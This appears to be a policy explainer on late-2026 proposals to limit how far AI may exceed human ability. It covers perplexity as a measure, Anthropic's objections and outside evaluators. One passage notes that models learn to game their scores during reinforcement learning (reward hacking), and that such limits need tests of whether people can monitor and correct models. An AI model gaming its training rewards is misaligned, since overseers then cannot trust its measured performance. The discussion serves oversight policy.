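Developers could agree on triggers without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

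OpenAI's proposal would reverse the usual burden of proof. A company would have to stop at the limit until it had shown that it could go further safely, whereas the kill-switch bill lets a model keep running until the government finds that something has gone wrong. If the evidence about misalignment remained unclear, OpenAI's proposed limit would stay in place.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next, and the text has *N* of them, then

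loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using this measure. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee calls it a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill still use computing power to decide which models they cover.

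Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it is measured after the initial training on text but before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. It is also easy to game. And a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

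The last drawback is a particular problem for misalignment because models learn to game their scores during reinforcement learning. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore encourage more of the training that produces reward hacking. Perplexity, like task length, does not measure a model's aims, so a limit would also need a separate test of whether people could monitor and correct the model, and someone to judge the result.

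OpenAI's proposal names no such judge. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan's three objections are about the measure rather than the judge. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures, but none of those tasks includes the power to stop a model.

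Anthropic also announced a delay on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait gives staff time to look for problems, but it isn't a trigger unless the company has decided what finding would extend it.

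State lawmakers Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on pacing that third parties would verify, as Wiener's office announced. They stressed that it would not replace legislation. An outside verifier could tell the public that a company had exceeded an agreed limit, but without a law or an enforceable contract, the company could keep training.
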